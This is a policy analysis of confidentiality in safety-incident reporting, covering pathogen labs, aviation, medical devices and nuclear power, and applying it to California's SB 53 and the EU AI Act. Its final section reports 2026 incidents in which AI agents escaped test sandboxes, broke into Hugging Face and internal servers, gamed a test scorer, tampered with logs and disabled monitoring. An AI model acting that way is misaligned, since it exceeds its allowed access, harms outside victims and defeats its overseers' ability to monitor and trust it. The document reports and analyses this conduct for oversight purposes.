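In July 2019 CDC ordered the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to stop its select agent work. The public learned of the order in early August. CDC declined to give its reasons, citing national security, the New York Times reported. The institute said that one problem was its wastewater decontamination system, which had been unreliable since a flood the year before. A Washington television station later obtained redacted inspection findings that described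 staff failing to wear proper respiratory protection.

The institute had previously been more open than its regulator. In January 2013 it posted its accident figures for 2010 and 2011. In 2010, staff entered its second-highest-containment laboratories 40,631 times and had 34 safety incidents, 15 of them possible exposures. The national reports do not give incident rates like this. The institute also explained that the rate in its highest-containment laboratories had risen in 2011 because it had started to record pinholes in gloves.

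### Two more open systems

NIH-funded research, sometimes done in the same buildings as select agent work, falls under different disclosure rules. The NIH Guidelines, which cover genetically engineered material, require institutions to have biosafety committees and to release the minutes of committee meetings to the public on request. In July 2007 the Sunshine Project used such minutes to publish details of nine accidents at high-containment laboratories. Four of the accidents had exposed workers.

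The minutes were often uninformative even to people who had the right to see them. *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (Hammond, 2007) describes a survey of 100 institutions with high-containment laboratories. Only 27 percent routinely named the pathogens in their minutes, as NIH had told them to. Hammond's group also checked the minutes against public databases of federal grants for work that appeared to need high containment. Only two of the 100 institutions had minutes showing that the committee had reviewed every such grant. Some of the mismatch may come from the grant databases rather than the committees, but a reader of the minutes could not tell which.

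NIH's incident reports are more useful than the select agent programme's total of 273 because they describe particular accidents. In 2020 the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained reports that the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill had filed with NIH. They covered 28 incidents over about five years, six of which involved coronaviruses created in the laboratory, and recorded mouse bites and what the university did for the researchers afterwards. The university blacked out many details about the viruses, but readers could still judge whether its response had been cautious enough, which they can't do from a total.

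Canada publishes more about causes while still protecting identities. Its federal reporting system, launched in December 2015, covers more than 1,000 licensed facilities. The annual reports, the latest of which is *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, break incidents down by type of organisation, activity under way and root cause. An officer planning safety training can use these figures without knowing which laboratory had the accident.

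From 2016 to 2022 the Canadian system confirmed 361 incidents that exposed 781 people, 25 of whom developed a confirmed or suspected infection, according to *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*. The system also received 355 reports of incidents without an exposure. Canada's rules cover many common pathogens that are not select agents, so these numbers do not show that Canadian laboratories are more dangerous than American ones.

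Canadian officials received only one theft report in those years. An institution filed it in 2019 after a student threatened to steal a biological agent. Officials followed up, found that no theft had taken place and ruled the incident out. The published account does not name the institution or the agent, but it reports the outcome.

### Would names help a thief?

CDC mainly responds to requests for more openness by saying that the information could help someone steal a pathogen. When it suspended Texas A&M's work, a spokesman said that security concerns prevented it from publishing the list of affected agents. The worry is reasonable, since a thief could learn from a notice of release which agent a laboratory holds and in which room.

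Hammond accepted that concern but thought it justified very little secrecy. After making more than 1,000 records requests, he told Congress that laboratories could address it by removing room numbers and details of security systems, which many records did not contain anyway. He was an advocate for disclosure and had no way to know what a patient thief could piece together from many harmless-looking documents. A small company that has never advertised its work with anthrax also has more to lose from being named than a university whose scientists publish papers about it.

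The reply is therefore strongest as a reason to withhold the storage location, the security arrangements, any holdings that are not already public and any theft still under investigation. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the name of an institution known worldwide for this work, such as the one at Fort Detrick. An official who still wanted to protect a laboratory's holdings could publish only its name or only the agent.

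When a notice of release includes the date of an accident, its cause, the number of people exposed, how long the laboratory took to report it or whether the laboratory was punished, the disclosure bar covers those facts. The risk of theft is no reason to hide them, since it would not help a thief to know, for example, that a technician's glasses fitted badly.

The programme's own report for 2024 gives more detail about security than about accidents. It briefly describes each matter the programme referred to the FBI, including a trespasser and a suspected phishing e-mail, but describes none of the 273 releases individually. If officials can describe a trespass without helping future intruders, they could also describe a spill without helping them.

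Texas A&M provides a small test of whether publicizing a laboratory's security weaknesses leads to theft. The investigators' report, made public in September 2007, showed that the university had lost track of vials and let unapproved people near select agents. Henkel and colleagues found no report of a theft from any laboratory through 2010. But Texas A&M had stopped its select agent work by the time the report came out, so the case is weak evidence about the risk of publishing a weakness that a laboratory has not yet fixed.

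## Does confidentiality make organisations report more?

The risk of theft can justify only part of the secrecy around accident reports. The more familiar argument for secrecy is that organisations will report more of their failures, and describe them more honestly, if they do not fear bad publicity. If that is right, it could justify withholding even reports that would be harmless to publish.

### When does it pay to report?

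A developer that cares only about money will report an incident if reporting costs less than it can expect to lose by hiding the incident. In symbols, it reports when

C < q(F + D)

where C is the cost of reporting, q is the chance that somebody discovers the concealment, F is the fine for it, and D is the added damage from getting caught, such as lawsuits and lost customers.

In an invented example, reporting costs $10 million if the public can read the report and $2 million if only the government can. F is $1 million, the most California can seek for a single violation, and D is $20 million.

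| Chance of discovery (q) | Expected loss from hiding | If reports are public (cost 10) | If reports are confidential (cost 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5 | Reports | Reports |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | Hides | Reports |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | Hides | Reports, but only just |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | Hides | Hides |

When reports are public, the company discloses an incident only if the chance of discovery is above 48 percent, compared with just under 10 percent when reports are confidential.

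That comparison favours secrecy, but it assumes that secrecy leaves q unchanged. Secrecy could lower q because it keeps outsiders from noticing that a report is missing, as it did at Texas A&M. If it lowered q from 0.3 to 0.05, the company would hide the incident under either system, and the public would lose access without any increase in reporting.

Secrecy can also lower D, because much of the damage from getting caught comes from publicity. If the regulator discovered the concealment but kept that secret too, and D fell from 20 to 5 as a result, the company would report only if q were above one in three, even with confidential reports. A state that wants confidential reports therefore has good reason to publicise cases where companies failed to file them.

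A larger fine can encourage reporting as much as confidentiality does. With public reports, raising F from 1 to 85 would lower the break-even chance of discovery to the same 10 percent. The EU's maximum fine for a large developer is well above that, though a company might doubt that the Commission would ever impose it.

Use protection lowers C, the cost of reporting, because part of that cost is the penalty the company risks for the failure it describes. If that risk made up half of C in the example, where C is 2, a promise not to punish would cut C to 1, and the company would report even at q = 0.05.

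In the model, a report is either complete or missing, but the same reasoning applies to leaving out a single sentence. Corvane, the fictional developer, would weigh the consequences of admitting what it knew in January against the chance that somebody would notice the omission. Good evidence on candour would therefore cover what reports contain as well as how many arrive.

### What a count of reports can mean

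A regulator that receives 20 reports cannot tell from them alone whether companies had 100 incidents and reported 20 percent, or had 25 and reported 80 percent. If a new confidentiality rule raised the reporting rate from 20 to 80 percent, 25 incidents would produce 20 reports instead of five, and the rule's success would look like a fourfold rise in incidents.

Counts can also be too low because some reports are received but never recorded. In 1981 the US government fired most of its air traffic controllers for striking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then often cited a falling number of near-collision reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before. *Aviation Safety* (Moore 1987), a report for Congress, describes how the Aviation Consumer Action Project doubted this and obtained the raw reports under the Freedom of Information Act. It found a significant number from three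 of the FAA's nine regions that had never entered the national database. The FAA later acknowledged that near misses had risen steadily since the strike. It raised its figure for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589.

The pilots had filed their reports, but the FAA logged a report only after its inspectors had investigated it. They had not investigated every report, and some never reached headquarters. A consumer group could find the missing reports because FOIA gave it access to the originals. If Cal OES mislaid incident reports in the same way, SB 53's exemption would block a similar request.

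Even an accurate count of near misses was a poor measure of danger. The FAA set no minimum distance, so pilots judged for themselves what counted as a near miss. Moore notes that the agency found no correlation between near-miss reports and collisions. In 1985 it recorded 777 near misses, while the number of midair collisions was the second lowest in 20 years.

The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. Pilots and other aviation workers sent 107,879 reports in 2019 to the confidential system run by NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. In 2020 they sent 65,656, a fall of 39 percent, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall doesn't mean that each flight became 39 percent safer. Similarly, a regulator comparing AI incidents from year to year would need to know how much developers had used their AI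 agents.

### Why pilots report to NASA

The FAA had tried to collect such reports itself, and from 1968 it promised not to punish those who reported near misses. McKenzie and Shughart's *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety* gives an average of 1,620 reported near misses a year from 1968 to 1971. The figure fell to 231 in 1972, when the immunity expired.

That is a fall of 86 percent, but the end of immunity may not explain all of it. In the law review article *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun (1980) says that the FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and the agency abandoned the programme. On that account, some of the fall in 1972 came from closing the programme. Many in aviation also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out the data they had given it, which was a reason to stop reporting regardless of the rules on punishment.

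The FAA started a broader programme in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, and the airline pilots' union told the agency that it could not be the one receiving them. NASA, which does research and has no power to punish pilots, took over in April 1976. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* records 1,464 reports in the first three months. Eisenbraun describes the increase as roughly tenfold, which is inconsistent with AOPA's figure of zero, but both accounts agree that the FAA's version had attracted very few reports.

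A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude can send NASA a form explaining what happened. Staff first check whether it describes a crime or an accident, because they must pass those reports to the authorities with the pilot's name. Otherwise, an analyst may telephone the pilot for more detail. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name, as proof of filing. It removes anything else that could identify the pilot and destroys the original form. After further analysis, NASA adds selected reports to a database that anyone can search online.

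The pilot gets two separate protections against punishment. The FAA may not use the report in a disciplinary case, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. And if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it may record a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
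- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it

Under the second protection, a report may prevent a suspension, so a pilot who thinks a controller may have noticed the mistake has more reason to file. The FAA complained in 1979 that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. SB 53 gives developers no similar protection.

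NASA's aviation reporting system drew out information that people would otherwise have kept to themselves. About 70 percent of the early reports described human error, and a NASA official told Congress that people often revealed mistakes they had told nobody else about. Some reports quickly led to changes. One pilot approaching Las Vegas at night was cleared to descend to 3,500 feet and learned only after repeated requests that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The pilot's report was the second of its kind, and the FAA changed its procedures there after NASA passed on the warning.

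Yet NASA's system publishes many of the accounts of what happened, hiding who made the mistake. When the system began, the industry also had it remove airlines' names and the makes and models of aircraft, which gave companies some anonymity too. Aviation's success is therefore poor evidence for a rule like SB 53's, which withholds the whole report.

### Immunity, anonymity or a different recipient

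Several protections changed at about the same time, so the surge in reports in 1976 does not show which one mattered most. NASA replaced the FAA as recipient, and the FAA negotiated immunity and anonymity with the main aviation organisations. Eisenbraun traces the waiver of punishment to a 1975 FAA circular. If pilots already had some immunity under the programme that failed, the change of recipient explains more of the increase.

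In March 1979, FAA administrator Langhorne Bond proposed ending the waiver but keeping the anonymity. He said the waiver had prevented 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. Representative John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that the waiver was not the main reason these actions were blocked. In about 28 percent of the blocked cases, the FAA had not asked NASA within the 45-day limit whether a report existed. In another 40 percent, he found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures.

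Pilots and controllers warned that people would stop reporting. Some of them misunderstood the proposal and thought the FAA could build cases from the reports themselves. Their mistake is relevant evidence because a protection encourages candour only if people believe in it, and many of them did not trust the FAA.

The two sides compromised. A timely report had protected everyone involved in an incident, but would now protect only the person who filed it, and only if that person had no earlier violation. Anonymity did not change, so the compromise partially tested how much immunity pilots needed.

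Reporting did not collapse, at least in the long run. NASA received a little over 5,000 reports a year at first. *ASRS*, a NASA paper in favour of confidential reporting, puts the total at 500,000 by 2001, and NASA had received more than two million by the end of 2023. The narrower immunity was evidently enough to keep the system going, though pilots might not have kept reporting without any immunity.

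The growth is also a weak measure of candour, because people can now file online and many airlines forward reports from their own safety programmes. The 1979 compromise may also have raised the count, as Eisenbraun expected, because each crew member now needed to file a separate report to gain protection. NASA combines reports about the same event into one database record, but its headline totals count every report.

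*ASRS* warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. It also lists the Veterans Health Administration and other medical providers among those who favour applying the model in their own field. Like a pilot, a nurse who gives a wrong dose must decide whether to report a mistake that colleagues may have missed, with their own career at stake. If non-punitive reporting works in hospitals, that supports using it for individuals outside aviation, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a hospital's owners would report their own failures to a regulator.

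### Device failures that surgeons could not see

Medical devices offer a closer comparison with SB 53, because their manufacturers must by law report injuries and malfunctions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts most of these reports in a public database called MAUDE, which doctors and engineers search for signs of trouble. From about 2000, it let some manufacturers instead send periodic spreadsheets that the public could not see. Kaiser Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed in 2019 that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016.

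The FDA introduced the spreadsheets to save work, not to encourage candour. About 15 staff had been reading thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who proposed the spreadsheets, said they let reviewers look for new problems and sudden increases.

For example, in 2016 the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden database. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, had searched the public database after a stapler locked up during an operation, and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

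The number of hidden reports rose from 431,000 in 2014 to 481,000 in 2017, so secrecy was at least compatible with heavy reporting to the regulator. It is less clear that secrecy caused it. The spreadsheets made reporting cheaper for manufacturers as well as keeping it private. And according to Kessler, large numbers of reports had begun to arrive before the spreadsheets existed, after scandals over under-reporting led to criminal penalties for companies. In the model's terms, F seems to have risen before the spreadsheets were introduced.

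The FDA revoked most of the exemptions in 2017. Medtronic, a large manufacturer, had publicly reported 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving its surgical staples in 2015. In 2018 it reported 11,000, so it kept filing embarrassing reports in great numbers once the public could read them. Many of these were probably reports of a kind that it had previously sent in private, so the increase is not evidence of an elevenfold rise in failures or in candour. Without the private total for 2015, we also can't tell whether the company's total reporting fell somewhat.

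Secrecy also made mistakes in the reports harder to catch. Manufacturers were not supposed to include deaths in the spreadsheets, except for some linked to certain heart valves. Kaiser Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 176 deaths, about a third of which fell outside that exception. Before the database's release, an outsider who wanted the details had to file a FOIA request and could wait up to two years.

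The FDA had begun to disclose some of the data before the exposé. From 2017, manufacturers that used the spreadsheets also had to file a public report of each quarter's total number of events, as the FDA explained when it released the data. Doctors could then see how often a device failed, but not how. In June 2019 the agency ended the programme, which had collected more than six million reports under 108 exemptions, according to MedTech Dive. It kept a summary option for less serious malfunctions, with the data open to the public, Medical Device Network reported.

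Publicity also seems to have changed what the FDA did with information it already had. The FDA had been receiving the hidden stapler reports for almost two decades. Soon after the first article appeared, it began a review of stapler safety, and by October 2021 it had issued new guidance and placed staplers under stricter oversight. The timing does not prove that the article caused the review, but the FDA had evidently not felt much pressure to act when it had a full set of reports that were confidential.

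### Nuclear power's two channels

American nuclear plants report through a public channel and a confidential one. Their owners must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about events such as shutdowns, and anyone can read those reports. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which regularly evaluates each plant against standards higher than the law requires. The public cannot see these evaluations. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) reports that NRC inspectors must read them but may not take copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action.

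INPO officials told GAO that publicity would make plant staff less open. They also feared that a plant owner who was criticised publicly would become defensive and do only what the rules required. GAO did not test either claim, but both are plausible. The second is a useful addition to the model because it concerns what a company tries to achieve as well as what it admits.

A court nearly collected evidence on this question in the *Critical Mass* case, in which a public-interest group had sued to see reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 1991 three judges of the D.C. Circuit asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO. The full court set that decision aside before rehearing the case. It then ruled, by seven votes to four, that as "a matter of common sense" disclosure would jeopardise the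 supply of volunteered information. The court may have been right, but its ruling is not evidence of how much confidentiality increases candour.

The downside of secrecy was easier to document. The NRC was issuing about 90 public notices a year to warn plants of possible safety problems. GAO found about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC had decided against a notice because INPO had already sent the industry a confidential warning. One case concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. The plants' own event reports remained public, but the NRC did not publish its judgement that other plants might have the same fault. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

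Confidential review also replaced some of the government's own work. In 1981 the NRC sent teams of experienced inspectors to examine management at ten plants. It then cut these inspections to between three and six a year because INPO was doing something similar. NRC staff considered INPO's evaluations more comprehensive, so safety may not have suffered, but the public had fewer independent findings to read. The group that sued also alleged that the NRC had dropped plans for much wider compulsory reporting when INPO offered its voluntary system instead.

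Meanwhile, the public channel kept working. The NRC stations inspectors at the plants, and its staff told GAO that they usually knew about significant problems before INPO raised them. When the regulator is that likely to find out anyway (a high q), an owner has little to gain from hiding an event, even if reporting it is expensive. Cal OES has no staff at Corvane, so it is probably less likely to learn of an event there on its own.

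### Pilots and the companies that employ them

SB 53 combines features that these systems mostly keep apart.

| System | Who reports | Does the law require it? | What the public can read | Can the regulator use the report to punish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | Individuals | No | Anonymous accounts | No, except for crimes and accidents |
| FDA device summaries before 2017 | Manufacturers | Yes | Almost nothing | Yes |
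| Nuclear event reports | Plant owners | Yes | The reports | Yes |
| INPO evaluations | Plant owners and staff | No | Nothing | No |
| SB 53 incident reports | Developers | Yes | At most, annual totals | Yes |

California's SB 53 most resembles the FDA's old summaries. There is little sign that secrecy made manufacturers more candid with the FDA, and good evidence that it misled surgeons. The best evidence for confidential reporting comes from aviation, where individuals volunteer accounts of their own mistakes to an agency that cannot punish them, but this evidence applies only weakly to SB 53. Pilots mostly fear losing their licences, which anonymity and immunity can protect, whereas a developer cannot report anonymously and fears lawsuits, lost customers and tighter regulation.

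*ASRS* similarly argues that when airlines run safety programmes for their own staff, the company's worries about liability can distort an investigation, even if employees have some immunity. The airline may also suppress findings that would embarrass it or help a competitor.

The accident that led to NASA's system shows that employees can report a danger frankly to their own company without other companies learning of it. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington at night misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. They reported it to United's new internal programme, and the company warned its other pilots but had no established way to warn anyone else. Six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in cloud and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. *Cross-Industry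 Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes it as "an accident waiting to happen". Similarly, if Dana Ruiz used Corvane's internal channel to report the weakness in its logging settings, Corvane could fix it, but another developer with the same weakness might not be warned.

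## How do the rules apply to the AI agent break-ins of 2026?

Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI said the intruders were its own agents. The break-in was the first serious test of the California and EU reporting laws, and neither law clearly required OpenAI to report it.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and kept the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got around those restrictions on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, took control of parts of its systems and downloaded private code. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most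 of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, did the rest.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local's report on their findings, about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents took four hours to find a way to cheat throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this effort gained them nothing because the scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

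On 19 July, agents in other test runs broke into OpenAI's own research computers, some by reusing access the earlier agents had left behind. They gained administrative control of a cluster of machines and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. OpenAI says neither intrusion affected its customers' data.

Anthropic has disclosed escapes too. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test, which it dates to April, of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. A researcher challenged the model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. It did both, then built a route to the wider internet that the researcher had not asked for. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-outs similar to OpenAI's within days of the Hugging Face news. Mission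 Local reports that the models in those cases got into the working systems of outside organisations.

### Who knew, and when

OpenAI had warnings for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training get past a block on internet access | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board, and they let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call responders |
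| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software server | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stops an intruder it cannot identify |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure | The public |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the intrusion into its research computers | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | Hugging Face |
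| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | The public, which now hears of the earlier warnings |

OpenAI told its victim within about a day of the alert that started its investigation, but nine days after the agents first got in.

Much less is on record about what the companies told governments. Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, without giving names or dates.

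Whether OpenAI sent anything to Cal OES is not public. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on 10 August that the break-in did not meet the threshold for a report. SB 53 protects the report itself from records requests, but it doesn't expressly forbid Cal OES to say that one has arrived, or OpenAI to publish its own copy, so confidentiality does not explain the silence on whether a report exists. If OpenAI sent a voluntary report, Snow's conclusion would make it harder to withhold under the exemption for critical safety incidents.

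Hennis wrote that OpenAI filed a serious incident report in the EU that it may not have been required to file. But in September a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on one security incident. The two statements may concern different events. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Article 78 keeps much of what a report would contain confidential.

### Did the break-in meet California's tests?

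Nobody was hurt, so SB 53's categories for stolen model weights and loss of control do not apply. Nothing suggests the damage came near $1 billion. The remaining clause covers models that deceive their developer, and it has three conditions.

The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena noted that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, but the August reports did. Greenblatt says that the agents tried to tamper with logs, and OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their own work to hide their cheating from the scorer. OpenAI adds that the attempts it observed did not change the logs its monitors see, and that there was little sign of agents trying to fool human reviewers.

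A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that a scorer only marks a test and is not a control or a form of monitoring. The state could reply that OpenAI used the scorer to check what its agents had done, and that the clause does not clearly require the deception to succeed. The state's reading seems slightly better, but a court could accept either one.

The second condition is that the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reads this exception as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception probably doesn't cover OpenAI, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill on set tasks, not to produce a real attack on another company. The wording supports them, since the exception refers to an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI wanted its agents to hack the test's targets, not to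 falsify their records.

The exception would apply more strongly to Anthropic's Mythos test, because the researcher asked the model to escape and the test was meant to elicit that behaviour. The exception less clearly covers the model's unrequested route to the internet. However, KQED does not describe any deception in that case, and without deception the clause would not apply.

The last condition, that the incident demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that an attack with limited financial harm is far less serious than mass injury. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, which is what happened here on a smaller scale. OpenAI has also called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models present the possibility of loss-of-control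 incidents, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that the incident showed no material increase in risk.

Cal OES's conclusion is defensible, but Snow announced it 16 days before OpenAI and the investigators published their evidence about the logs. The office may have seen some of that evidence privately. If not, it had good reason to reconsider its conclusion in September.

A later disclosure fits the clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is close to what the fictional Corvane's agent did. Because the agents were in internal use, OpenAI would have more trouble relying on the exception for evaluations. The main dispute would be whether the episode demonstrated greater catastrophic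 risk.

### Which EU harm, and which model?

EU law also requires a harm, and the break-in does not fit easily into any of the four categories of harm. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classifies it as a disruption of critical infrastructure. But an AI system generated that label, and the OECD says the database does not represent its official views. The AI Act also requires the disruption to be serious and irreversible, but Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself.

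Harm to property is a better argument, since the agents copied four private code repositories and exposed credentials that Hugging Face had to replace. Whether that harm is "serious" is uncertain, because the company still has its code. A breach of fundamental-rights obligations would be easiest to show if the agents had taken personal data. OpenAI says the agents obtained limited internal data from Hugging Face. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. If one of those governments was in the EU, that attack would be a stronger candidate for a report than the Hugging Face break-in.

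The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, would have required an initial report by 25 July, five days after OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in. But this requirement arguably applies only if one of the Act's harms had occurred.

OpenAI could also argue that the Act doesn't cover the models involved. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Read literally, the Act's exclusion for models still in research may exempt it entirely. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a commercial version. Agents running that model repeated part of the break-in on another Hugging Face server and copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI could still reply that the version in the test, which had fewer safeguards than the commercial one, was also a research model.

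If OpenAI is right, its duty to report depends on which of its models did the damage, even though the harm to Hugging Face was the same either way. The Act's preamble supports the opposite reading, but it is not binding. Anthropic could make the same argument as OpenAI about the early version of Mythos if it had not yet released the model.

### If escape without injury had been enough

A pathogen laboratory must report an escape from primary containment even when nobody falls ill. If AI developers had the same duty and the sandbox counted as primary containment, OpenAI would have had to report every stage of these events.

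| Event | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Laboratory threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet, late May | No | No | Yes |
| Agents take over an internal server, found 5 July | No | No | Yes |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Cal OES says no, but the deception clause is arguable | Disputed | Yes |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's research computers, 19 July | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

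The first notice would have been due in late May, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The takeover of the internal server resembles a flask breaking inside a sealed room, because the agents had left the sandbox but were still inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after finding that takeover. A regulator that had been notified and had the power to inspect could have asked what had changed.

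A duty to report might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July takeover did not understand the significance of the message board, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. A duty to report does little when the people who see the escape don't tell the people who file the reports, as CDC found with its bird flu samples in 2014. The responders who traced the 27 June alert to the message board knew that agents were misusing the server, but advised that the test did not have to stop.

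A laboratory-style threshold would also produce many more reports. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53's loss-of-control category covers such a case only if it causes an injury. An office with specialist staff could manage 80 reports from one developer, since the select agent programme received 273 reports of releases in 2024.

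### California's lawsuit and the Commission's questions

On 16 November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, even though it knew that the models were dangerous and the test environment had flaws.

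The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and surrender the profits from those at issue. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. That is far less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but the total would depend on how many violations the court found.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. It says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, a broader reporting duty would have required OpenAI to send information that the Attorney General could not get by subpoena.

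OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the organisations it had notified, and said it would keep working with the Attorney General's office. The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI discovered the attack, and OpenAI's monitoring looks much worse in the state's version. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. In OpenAI's account, its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files the next day. Hugging Face then confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

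Bonta's evidence against OpenAI includes the company's own October disclosure about agents disabling monitoring. No rule stops him from using what a company has published or reported. Other developers may conclude that they should publish less, but the state mainly accuses OpenAI of giving false assurances, and saying less about incidents would not make such assurances true.

The Alabama Attorney General's office announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Mission Local reports that members of Congress have demanded records with little success.

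The European Commission sent questions to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc reported that in early December it was still assessing their replies, and Faisal described it as preparing its first cases under the AI Act. Article 78's confidentiality rules cover the companies' answers, so the public may not learn whether either relies on the research exclusion until the Commission publishes a decision or a dispute reaches court.

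### Where the public's information came from

Hugging Face was the first to tell the public. KQED reports that Hugging Face's July disclosure described more than 17,000 automated actions. The company published a 23-page account later that month, which Fortune (2026) contrasts with the seven-point update that OpenAI published alongside it. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's duty on model providers applies to Hugging Face as a victim, so a system that relied only on developers' reports would have missed the fullest early source.

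Only OpenAI could explain what had happened inside its own systems. Its 38-page technical report goes far beyond the short statement that SB 53 requires, and includes the embarrassing fact that staff saw warning signs in May. But the company chose when to disclose this. The first statement from OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

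OpenAI may also have had little choice about admitting its role. Hugging Face's own investigation had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, so it could probably have identified the attacker without help. The chance of discovery, in terms of the earlier model, was therefore high. But OpenAI also described the 19 July intrusion in detail, even though there was no outside victim to expose it. Mission Local says that Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

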